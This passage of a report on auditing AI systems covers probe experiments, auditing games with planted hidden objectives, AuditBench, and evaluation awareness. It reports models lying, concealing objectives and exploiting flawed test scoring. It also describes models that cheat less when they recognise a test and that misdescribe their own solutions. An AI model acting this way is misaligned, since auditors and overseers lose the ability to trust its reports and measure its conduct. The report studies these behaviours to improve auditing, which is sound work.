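| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
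| Measure of success | Average error of the estimated gap | AUROC | AUROC |

The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and mapped the results. If an auditor with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and more access, one resource can replace the other, and auditors and companies can negotiate over how much of each to allow.

### Fairness gaps, falsified answers and lies

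For the fairness audit, the researchers trained each classifier on its own artificial data, with five inputs including a person's group. They rewarded some classifiers for treating the two groups differently and penalised others for it, so the demographic parity gaps varied widely. The probe received a set of queries, split evenly between the groups, and the classifier's responses.

Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error in the estimated gap by only one to three percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by two to ten points, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by four to ten points. The outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the gap, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

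In the falsification audit, the developer receives a query about one input but returns the model's response to another. For example, the vendor of the hiring software might send the score of a different CV from the one the auditor asked about. To make the fraud hard to spot, the researchers picked the most similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at an AUROC of about 0.50, which is chance, regardless of their size or the number of queries, because the answer doesn't show which input it belongs to.

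Greater access helped more here than anything else. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the score behind the answer added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it plausibly keeps details about the applicant that later layers discard. Together these gains raised the average AUROC to only about 0.69, although that average includes very small probes and auditors with one query per model. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

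The auditor in this experiment does not have the model's weights and sees only the activations that the developer sends. Someone with the weights could rerun the query and compare the answers without a probe. The result is therefore most useful for auditors who depend on what a company chooses to send them. The developer in the experiment sent genuine activations from the substitute input. Goyal, Cen and Ho expect that inventing several layers of consistent activations would be harder than changing an answer, but they did not test a developer who tried.

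The lie-detection experiments used a public collection of honest and dishonest replies from the four language models. Each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

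Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. More conversations also helped, mostly when the probe had no access to hidden layers. With 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, the AUROC was 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached with 100 conversations and one layer. With 3,000 conversations and one layer, it was 0.98, so the probe would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply 98% of the time. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

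The value of access varied a lot between models. Using only the text of the replies, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma, Google's open model, and 0.78 for Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was also the only model for which extra conversations could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator who based an access rule on Gemma would probably require too little access from other developers.

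The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With all the data and access available, their AUROC averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new ones. In one new kind, a user admits to wanting to cause harm, and the model denies knowing something it knows. In another, the model faces similar pressure and picks a different answer than it does in neutral conditions. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

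A likely reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie. On Llama, the drop was smallest for a game in which the instructions can also tell the model to lie. Beyond about 560 conversations, results on new lies got slightly worse while results on familiar ones kept improving. For some kinds of lie, more access also worsened results. An auditor who tested the probe only on familiar lies would not notice that it was getting worse on new ones.

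Several features of these experiments make an auditor's job look easier than it is. The classifiers were tiny, and the researchers knew the truth in every case, because they had measured each gap on 10,000 further inputs, swapped the answers themselves and had labels for the lies. They could also train a probe on more than a thousand similar systems with known gaps, which an auditor of hiring software wouldn't have. The maps of results show the best of the 64 runs, while a real auditor may get only one. But a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources.

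### The auditing game and AuditBench

Human auditors have also looked for faults that researchers planted. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective, trained it to conceal the objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or getting high ratings in training by exploiting flaws in how the ratings work. Goyal, Cen and Ho recount that the three teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model through an interface, did not.

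The game had only four teams. If access had made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still have been a one in four chance that it was the team without access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the game also can't show which mattered.

The training data alone may have been enough. Marks and colleagues trained the model partly on documents about the behaviour they wanted, and a team that can search the data can find those documents. When a fault arises by accident, the data contain no such description of it. To measure the effect of each resource, someone would have to run the game with some teams given only the weights and others only the data. The three simulated audits don't settle the question either, because the auditor had no access to the weights or the data.

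Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the game repeatedly. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The behaviours included always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers trained some copies on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train them not to confess. This produced four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in all.

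The agent, which ran on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, succeeding if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools. With only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The three best tools were all black-box, and they raised success to between 51.6% and 58.0%. In each, a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts, such as the opening words of a reply, and the agent read how the model under audit continued them. Without the second model, the same methods did no better than chat, partly because the agent used them poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, for example, the agent never tried it.

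Tools that read or altered activations helped less. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by between three and four percentage points. One tool altered activations to make the model more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate with that tool was only 22.3%.

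No tool helped much with the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The best tool beat ordinary chat by 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how faulty models would arise in practice, so an auditor can't assume that the more encouraging figures from the other models apply.

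The comparison overstates what outsiders can do, because some of the black-box tools require more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window allows. A journalist or an academic may not be able to use them. The results also depend on the agent's skill, and a stronger agent might get more out of the activations. Planted behaviours, however, may make the white-box tools look more effective than they are, because narrow further training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. A fault that developed gradually throughout training could be harder to detect.

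### How much access is enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in early 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. As far as the public knew, the outside audits that leading developers agreed to at the time relied mainly on black-box access. Google had told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

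They argue in part that black-box tests can miss rare failures and hidden triggers. Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. An auditor who can't examine the two separately doesn't know what would happen if the filter failed.

An auditor with white-box access can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes searching for failures much faster than trial and error. The auditor can also train the model further to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could let auditors run any test on a model without letting them copy its weights, which would partly address the objection about secrecy.

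Cen and Alur defended black-box access in the same year, but only as a minimum. It works for any type of model and exposes less of the company's confidential information than deeper access does. These positions are compatible, since the minimum access for an informative audit may be too little for a rigorous one. Cen later worked with Goyal and Ho on the open question of which audits need more access.

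Their results support a narrower case against black-box audits. Access to the model's internals added little to the estimate of a fairness gap, so an auditor with limited bargaining power would do better to ask the hiring software's vendor for another 5,000 queries than for the model's activations. An auditor who suspects that the answers are falsified needs other evidence as well. AuditBench reports that skilful questioning can find hidden behaviours that the available white-box tools miss, but it also describes an earlier auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

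These studies do not test the parts of Casper and colleagues' case that depend on calculating better attacks or training the model further. The simulated audits went no further than reading activations. AuditBench also let the agent use tools that altered them, but not retrain the model. Although the studies found modest benefits from partial access, an auditor looking for a dangerous ability that a developer has trained a model to hide could still have good reason to ask for full access.

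### Interpretability as an audit tool

Interpretability is the study of how to turn a model's weights and activations into something people can understand. It is the only remedy for opacity that could work when a model's own engineers can't explain it.

One of AuditBench's models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned a specific law. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. The agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so it asked about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed its scepticism. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, the agent succeeded in 14 runs, compared with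 15 for each of two of the black-box tools.

A good clue doesn't help an auditor who can't interpret it. Another model, when it faced an impossible programming problem, wrote code that passed the specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, which were very close to the behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed it. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. The agent found that behaviour when a black-box tool made the model write the user's side of conversations, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

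In these cases the agent used interpretability to decide where to look, and still had to confirm the behaviour by questioning the model. Interpretability can't easily show that a model has no hidden behaviour. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, notes that the methods make errors and that researchers have no ground truth to check the results against. If a tool finds no sign of deception, the model may be honest or the tool may have missed the deception. Nanda thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could also get around black-box methods, and therefore recommends using them together with interpretability.

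Google DeepMind's interpretability team, to which Nanda belongs, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to practical safety problems. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), writing for the team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. The team thinks its tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

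Anthropic's team nevertheless regards the work as urgent, because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team also investigates incidents of model misbehaviour, where the central question is often why the model acted as it did. Outside investigators have had less use of such tools. Henry notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote 91 pages on a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026 without mentioning interpretability.

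### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave differently under test without anyone at the company wanting it to, whereas cheating by the company requires someone there to decide to do it. A cryptographic commitment to one model does not prevent this difference in behaviour, because the same weights produce the behaviour both in the test and in use.

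Recognising a test can bias a model's results in either direction. The model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it recognises a simulation in which nobody can get hurt. In tests of ability, it may do worse than it could, or use information about the test to get a higher score.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and longer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model whether each record came from a test or real use. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest one tested from each company scored highest. All of these models now have successors.

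These scores come from asking the models directly, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice by itself. This requires assuming that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on how the questions are worded, and using the same questions for every model understated some models' ability by up to 0.08. The examples of real use distort the scores too, because every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. A study with many of those conversations could produce a different ranking.

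A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so its written reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises tests. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned that it might be in a test in up to a third of its runs that involved scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

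Anthropic now also looks inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company had an investigator with interpretability tools review records of automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic does not yet trust this kind of tool as a main defence, so these percentages are best read as rough estimates of a rising trend.

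It is harder to establish how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when it was told in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

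On a larger set of similar traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But when peralice tried an ordinary programming task with accidental flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 exploited them. It had also misdescribed some of its solutions to the traps. From this, peralice concluded that the two models probably lie and exploit weak scoring about equally often, whereas an auditor who relied on the traps would have thought Fable 5.2 about three times as honest.

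Other research has found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test is different from acting on it. It cites an earlier study by Sheshadri and others in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they had reason to think someone was observing them. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found in 2026 that models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test in their reasoning. These studies used different models and situations, so they don't contradict peralice's result, but they show that a high rate of recognition is not enough reason to dismiss a test.

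To correct a result, an auditor would need to know how often the model recognises tests and how much that changes its behaviour. Suppose a model cheats on 34% of tasks when it doesn't recognise a test and on 7% when it does. If it recognises half the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a cheating rate of 20.5%. If it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will be 9.7%, although the model still cheats on about a third of real tasks. This is why cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing the 43% figure with little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

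Some auditors have decided they can't give an opinion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. The refusal was probably more useful to readers than a favourable report, but it left the developer's own assessment without an independent check.

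Auditors with white-box access can estimate the effect. Li and colleagues cite several teams that altered the activations associated with recognising a test and found that safety-relevant behaviour changed. Outsiders can't do this with closed models, but they can measure how recognisable their tests are and publish the figure with the results, as Li and colleagues recommend. They can also use test cases that look like real ones. Such cases should be fairly easy to make for the hiring software if its model reads one CV at a time, because a real CV with a different name looks like any other application. They are much harder to make for an AI agent that works for hours in an environment the auditor had to build.

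## Measuring systems that change after release

Even a test that a model can't distinguish from real use measures the system only as it was on the day of the test. The system can change afterward in four ways, and no single party can see all of them.

| What changes | Example in the hiring software | Who can see it directly |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The AI company replaces the language model, or the vendor retrains the ranking | The company that made the change |
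| Software or instructions around the model | The vendor rewrites the instructions it sends with every CV | The vendor; the AI company, for its own servers |
| Inputs or users | More applicants write their CVs with a chatbot | The retailer, and the vendor if it receives the CVs |
| The system's effects on its own data | The vendor retrains on people whom the ranking helped to select | Nobody, without several years of records from both vendor and retailer |

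A company can rewrite a model's system prompt, the instructions that accompany every request, in minutes without changing the weights. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Feedback changes a system more slowly. If recruiters interview only the top-ranked applicants, the vendor never learns how the others would have done, and retraining on the people hired can strengthen any preference the ranking started with.

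An auditor who repeats the same test queries every month can detect the first two kinds of change from the answers, but not changes in real applicants' CVs.

### ChatGPT in spring 2023

An early attempt to measure such changes led to a dispute about what a falling score means. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One task was to say whether a number was prime. Business Insider reported that in the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many users already suspected that the model had got worse, and the figures seemed to confirm it.

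The test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying primes collapsed between March and June used 500 numbers, all of them prime. For their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version almost always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it was not, so a change in the model's usual guess could account for most of the collapse. They also objected to the programming task, in which correct code failed if the model had added ordinary text around it. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does when given a particular prompt). Fine-tuning can change behaviour a lot while leaving capability much the same.

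Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A score of 84% looks too high for a model that merely guessed "prime". GPT-4 probably scored this well because Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes at random and so included many even numbers, which are easy to rule out, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with factors below 30. Chen and colleagues attributed part of GPT-4's drop to the June version not following a request to reason step by step. Its answers averaged four characters, down from 638 in March.

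The study showed how much a measured change can depend on the choice of test questions. It did not uncover a secret change, since OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a loss of capability, because it may break working products.

### Comparing an endpoint with the published model

Many companies sell access to the same open models through endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends queries. A company can save money by quantising a model (storing its weights less precisely), but this can change the model's answers. Customers tend to assume that each company runs the model as its developer published it.

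Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a way to check this from outside. The auditor runs a copy of the published model, sends the same 25 prompts to the copy and to the endpoint, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sources is then

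distance = (average similarity within the copy's answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

If both sources run the same model, answers are as similar across the sources as within them, so the distance is close to zero. The auditor repeats the calculation on pairs of samples from the copy to learn how large a distance can arise by chance.

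When the researchers quantised or watermarked models, the test detected the changes at a median rate of 77.4%, with false alarms limited to 5%. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. Retraining a model for one purpose may therefore change how it behaves on other tasks.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the published weights, even though the test allowed for two common levels of precision. Perplexity's endpoint for one small Llama model was about as far from the published model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine companies disclosed techniques that would alter the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and the code is public. Liang, a co-author, had co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao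 and colleagues disclose this and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

An endpoint can fail this test without being worse. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services that resell access to AI models, and warns that a pass does not certify that a service runs the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Closed models have no published weights, so the paper compared the resellers of those models with the developer's official service. The official service can be compared only with its own earlier answers.

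A dishonest provider might also recognise the test and send those queries to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that reduces this risk by avoiding recognisable query patterns, though the auditor still needs a genuine copy of the model.

The provider could instead use a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for this by examining the most unusual answers. Legitimate differences in settings mainly shift how typical all the answers are, while partial substitution adds some answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give.

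### Watching for silent changes

Regular testing has often been too expensive to continue. One public project tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a much cheaper method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send a model the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

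These numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, because other customers' requests and differences in hardware affect the calculation. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over many replies in two periods and calculate

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test that Gao and colleagues designed.

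The researchers checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced over 200 false alarms a day, so they counted a change only if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four were in models with published weights, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

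The providers confirmed none of the changes the researchers asked them about. Lambda and Nebius AI would not share details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and one suspected change probably affected only how the provider converted tokens into text.

Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied log probabilities when asked. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from its answers alone. The method searches for prompts where the two most likely next tokens are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can then noticeably alter how often each appears. In laboratory tests, it was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the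 next best black-box method.

### Changes that developers found late

Developers can see their own weights, software and logs, but they can still release a harmful change without noticing. In late April 2025, an OpenAI update caused GPT-4o to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began withdrawing it on Monday.

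OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the checks before release missed the update's sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI thinks these can favour agreeable answers. The user trial also relied partly on these ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and the model kept its name, as it had through several other major updates in less than a year.

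Anthropic took weeks to find a problem that began in August 2025. According to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company began on 5 August to send about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared in late August, one of which sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

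Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. Its own tests did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An outsider would probably have missed it too. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, 200 independent queries would have included fewer than two misrouted requests on average, with a 20% chance of none. An auditor using Google's cloud service would almost certainly have seen none, because the error affected less than 0.0004% of requests there. A cryptographic commitment to the model's weights would not have revealed the fault either, since the weights had not changed.

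### What a weekly test can notice

Suppose the hiring software passes 95% of an auditor's test queries, then drops to 92% after an unannounced change. If the auditor sends 200 queries a week, the expected number of failures rises from 10 to 16. The actual number varies by chance, so the auditor has to decide how many failures in a week should trigger an alarm. The binomial distribution gives the following results.

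| Failures that trigger an alarm | False alarms per year if nothing changes | Chance of noticing the drop in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| 18 or more | 0.6 | 34% |
| 16 or more | 2.3 | 54% |
| 14 or more | 6.8 | 74% |
| 12 or more | 15.6 | 88% |

Setting the alarm at 16 failures keeps the weekly false-alarm rate under 5%, but one week's test then detects the drop only slightly more than half the time. Lowering the threshold to 14 raises the chance of detection to 74% but almost triples the false alarms, to about one every eight weeks. If each false alarm triggers an investigation, the vendor may soon stop taking alarms seriously.

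These figures also hold only if the auditor knows the original pass rate exactly. If the 95% came from a single earlier test of 200 queries, the chance of noticing the drop at a 5% false-alarm rate is only about a third. If the auditor combined four weeks of results and set the alarm at 52 failures in 800 queries, they would notice the drop about 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate under 4%, but the software would have ranked a month's applicants by then.

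### Continuous auditing

Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating an audit as monitoring constraints under uncertainty. For the hiring software, a constraint might be that the acceptance rates of men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. The auditor would keep estimating the risk that the software violates this limit, require action when the risk becomes too high, and use the results to guide the next update. The proposal is a research agenda, and it requires a precisely stated constraint. This is feasible for acceptance rates but much harder for safety, which researchers often expect to recognise without defining it.

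Repeated testing also requires statistics that account for the repetition. If the alarm is set at 16 failures, an auditor testing software that hasn't changed has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Vadlamani and colleagues point to methods for sequential decisions, some of which stay valid no matter how often the auditor checks the results.

One such method uses a running score that starts at 1. In the example, the auditor multiplies the score by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 after each failure and by 0.92/0.95 ≈ 0.97 after each pass. If the true pass rate is still 95%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the rate has been 92% from the start, the score reaches 20 after an average of about 400 queries, or two weeks. The score shrinks while the software works well, so a later drop in the pass rate takes longer to detect. The auditor could restart the score every quarter,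 which would keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 20% a year.

Pass rates cover only part of what can go wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides monitoring after release into six categories. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 participants. The table applies the categories to the hiring software.

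| NIST category | Question for the hiring software | Difficulty that Rao and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the ranking still identify suitable applicants? | Detecting drift without correct answers to compare against |
| Operations | Does every CV get the same quality of service? | Logs scattered across many servers |
| Human factors | How do recruiters use the ranking? | Little research on how people and AI systems influence each other |
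| Security | Can applicants manipulate their scores with hidden text? | Models that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does the software still meet employment law? | Rules that change and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Do the same people get rejected by every employer that uses it? | Harms spread too thinly to appear in individual reports |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, which may mean researchers have neglected the subject. But the participants were not a random sample, and the report doesn't measure how often each difficulty occurs. It also leaves open who should do the monitoring, how often, and how monitoring differs from an audit.

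### Late outcomes and missing logs

Monitoring requires correct answers, which often arrive late or never. If the vendor defines a good hire as someone who stays for two years, it can't fully check this month's rankings until two years after the new hires start work, and it can never check the rejections. In the meantime, an auditor can watch for changes in the CVs or the scores. These changes are only a warning, since CVs may change without making the ranking less accurate. The ranking may also become less accurate while the CVs look the same.

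Logs could connect a score with its eventual outcome, but a vendor may delete them before the outcome is known. The EU's AI Act, as published in 2024, generally requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A vendor that deleted its logs after six months would have no scores to compare with outcomes two years later. It could instead delete the CVs and keep only each applicant's score, the date and the software version under a coded identifier, though even these may be personal data.

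Privacy also limits who can read the logs while they exist. Anthropic's rules restrict when its engineers may see users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported. The company says these rules protected users but made the bugs of August 2025 harder to reproduce. Outsiders face more restrictions, since companies may not be allowed to share personal data without consent and may have promised business customers confidentiality. Some companies publish summaries of large numbers of conversations instead. Rao and colleagues note that the more a summary protects individuals, the less detail it contains.

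### Agents with tools and memory

An AI agent's behaviour depends on the tools it can use and on what it remembers from earlier work. Two customers with the same model may therefore have agents that act differently. An auditor who tests an agent with an empty memory may learn little about one that has worked for a customer for months. The tools can also change, for instance when a website the agent uses is redesigned.

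In March and April 2026, three changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, noticeably worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes did not affect the model's weights. LeadDev reports that on 4 March Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasoned by default, and on 16 April it limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls.

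With the change of 26 March, Anthropic meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a bug instead cleared it at every later turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". A test using only short, new sessions would never have triggered the bug. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the agent reproduced the problems.

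To repeat an audit of an agent, an auditor would need a record of the model version, system prompt, settings, tools and memory contents. Long tasks are also expensive to run. An auditor who can afford only 20 a week is much less likely to detect a small drop in quality than one who can send 200 short queries.

### When an audit result should expire

Rao and colleagues list what should trigger a new evaluation as an open question. A rule based on the model's name would miss updates like those to GPT-4o. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) therefore asks whether the current configuration is the one evaluators tested, even if the provider considers it the same model.

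Voiding an audit after every detectable change would be too strict. A new graphics chip can alter a model's log probabilities without affecting anyone. Such a rule would also discourage repairs. If OpenAI had needed a new audit before correcting GPT-4o, users might have kept the flattering version for the six to eight weeks that Gomez and colleagues give for a rapid internal review. Returning to a version that has already passed should normally restore its earlier audit result, if the surrounding software and the way people use it have not changed.

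A better rule for deciding when a change voids an audit finding would depend on what the finding was about. New weights should void findings about behaviour, even on tasks unrelated to the retraining, because fine-tuning on one subject can change answers on others. They don't void findings about the data used to train the earlier version. A new system prompt, filter or tool should void findings about how the product behaves, but a finding that the underlying model can write dangerous code would still stand. After a change in hardware or numerical precision, the auditor could repeat a short test and void the original findings only if the results differ by more than a limit set in advance.

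The company has to report these changes, and outside monitoring can help check that it does. But there may be nobody who can report that applicants have started to write their CVs differently, or that the software's rankings have gradually changed the data used to retrain it. An audit of the hiring software would therefore also need an expiry date, even if the vendor never changes the code.

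## Audits of hiring, welfare and criminal justice systems

Auditors can have good data on a system and still disagree about whether it is fair. The best-known example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, calculates the scores from answers to 137 questions, given by defendants or taken by staff from their criminal records.

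*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes an audit that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016. Its reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the scores given before trial and matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. Their main comparison covered 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants.

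| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended (missed-case rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the right test was predictive value, which was about the same for both groups. Academic critics preferred a similar test, calibration, which requires each score to correspond to the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and COMPAS roughly passed that test too.

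Both sides could be right because they were answering different questions. A defendant who won't reoffend wants to know how likely the software is to rate them as dangerous anyway, while a judge looking at a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the conflict is unavoidable when two groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect. For any group,

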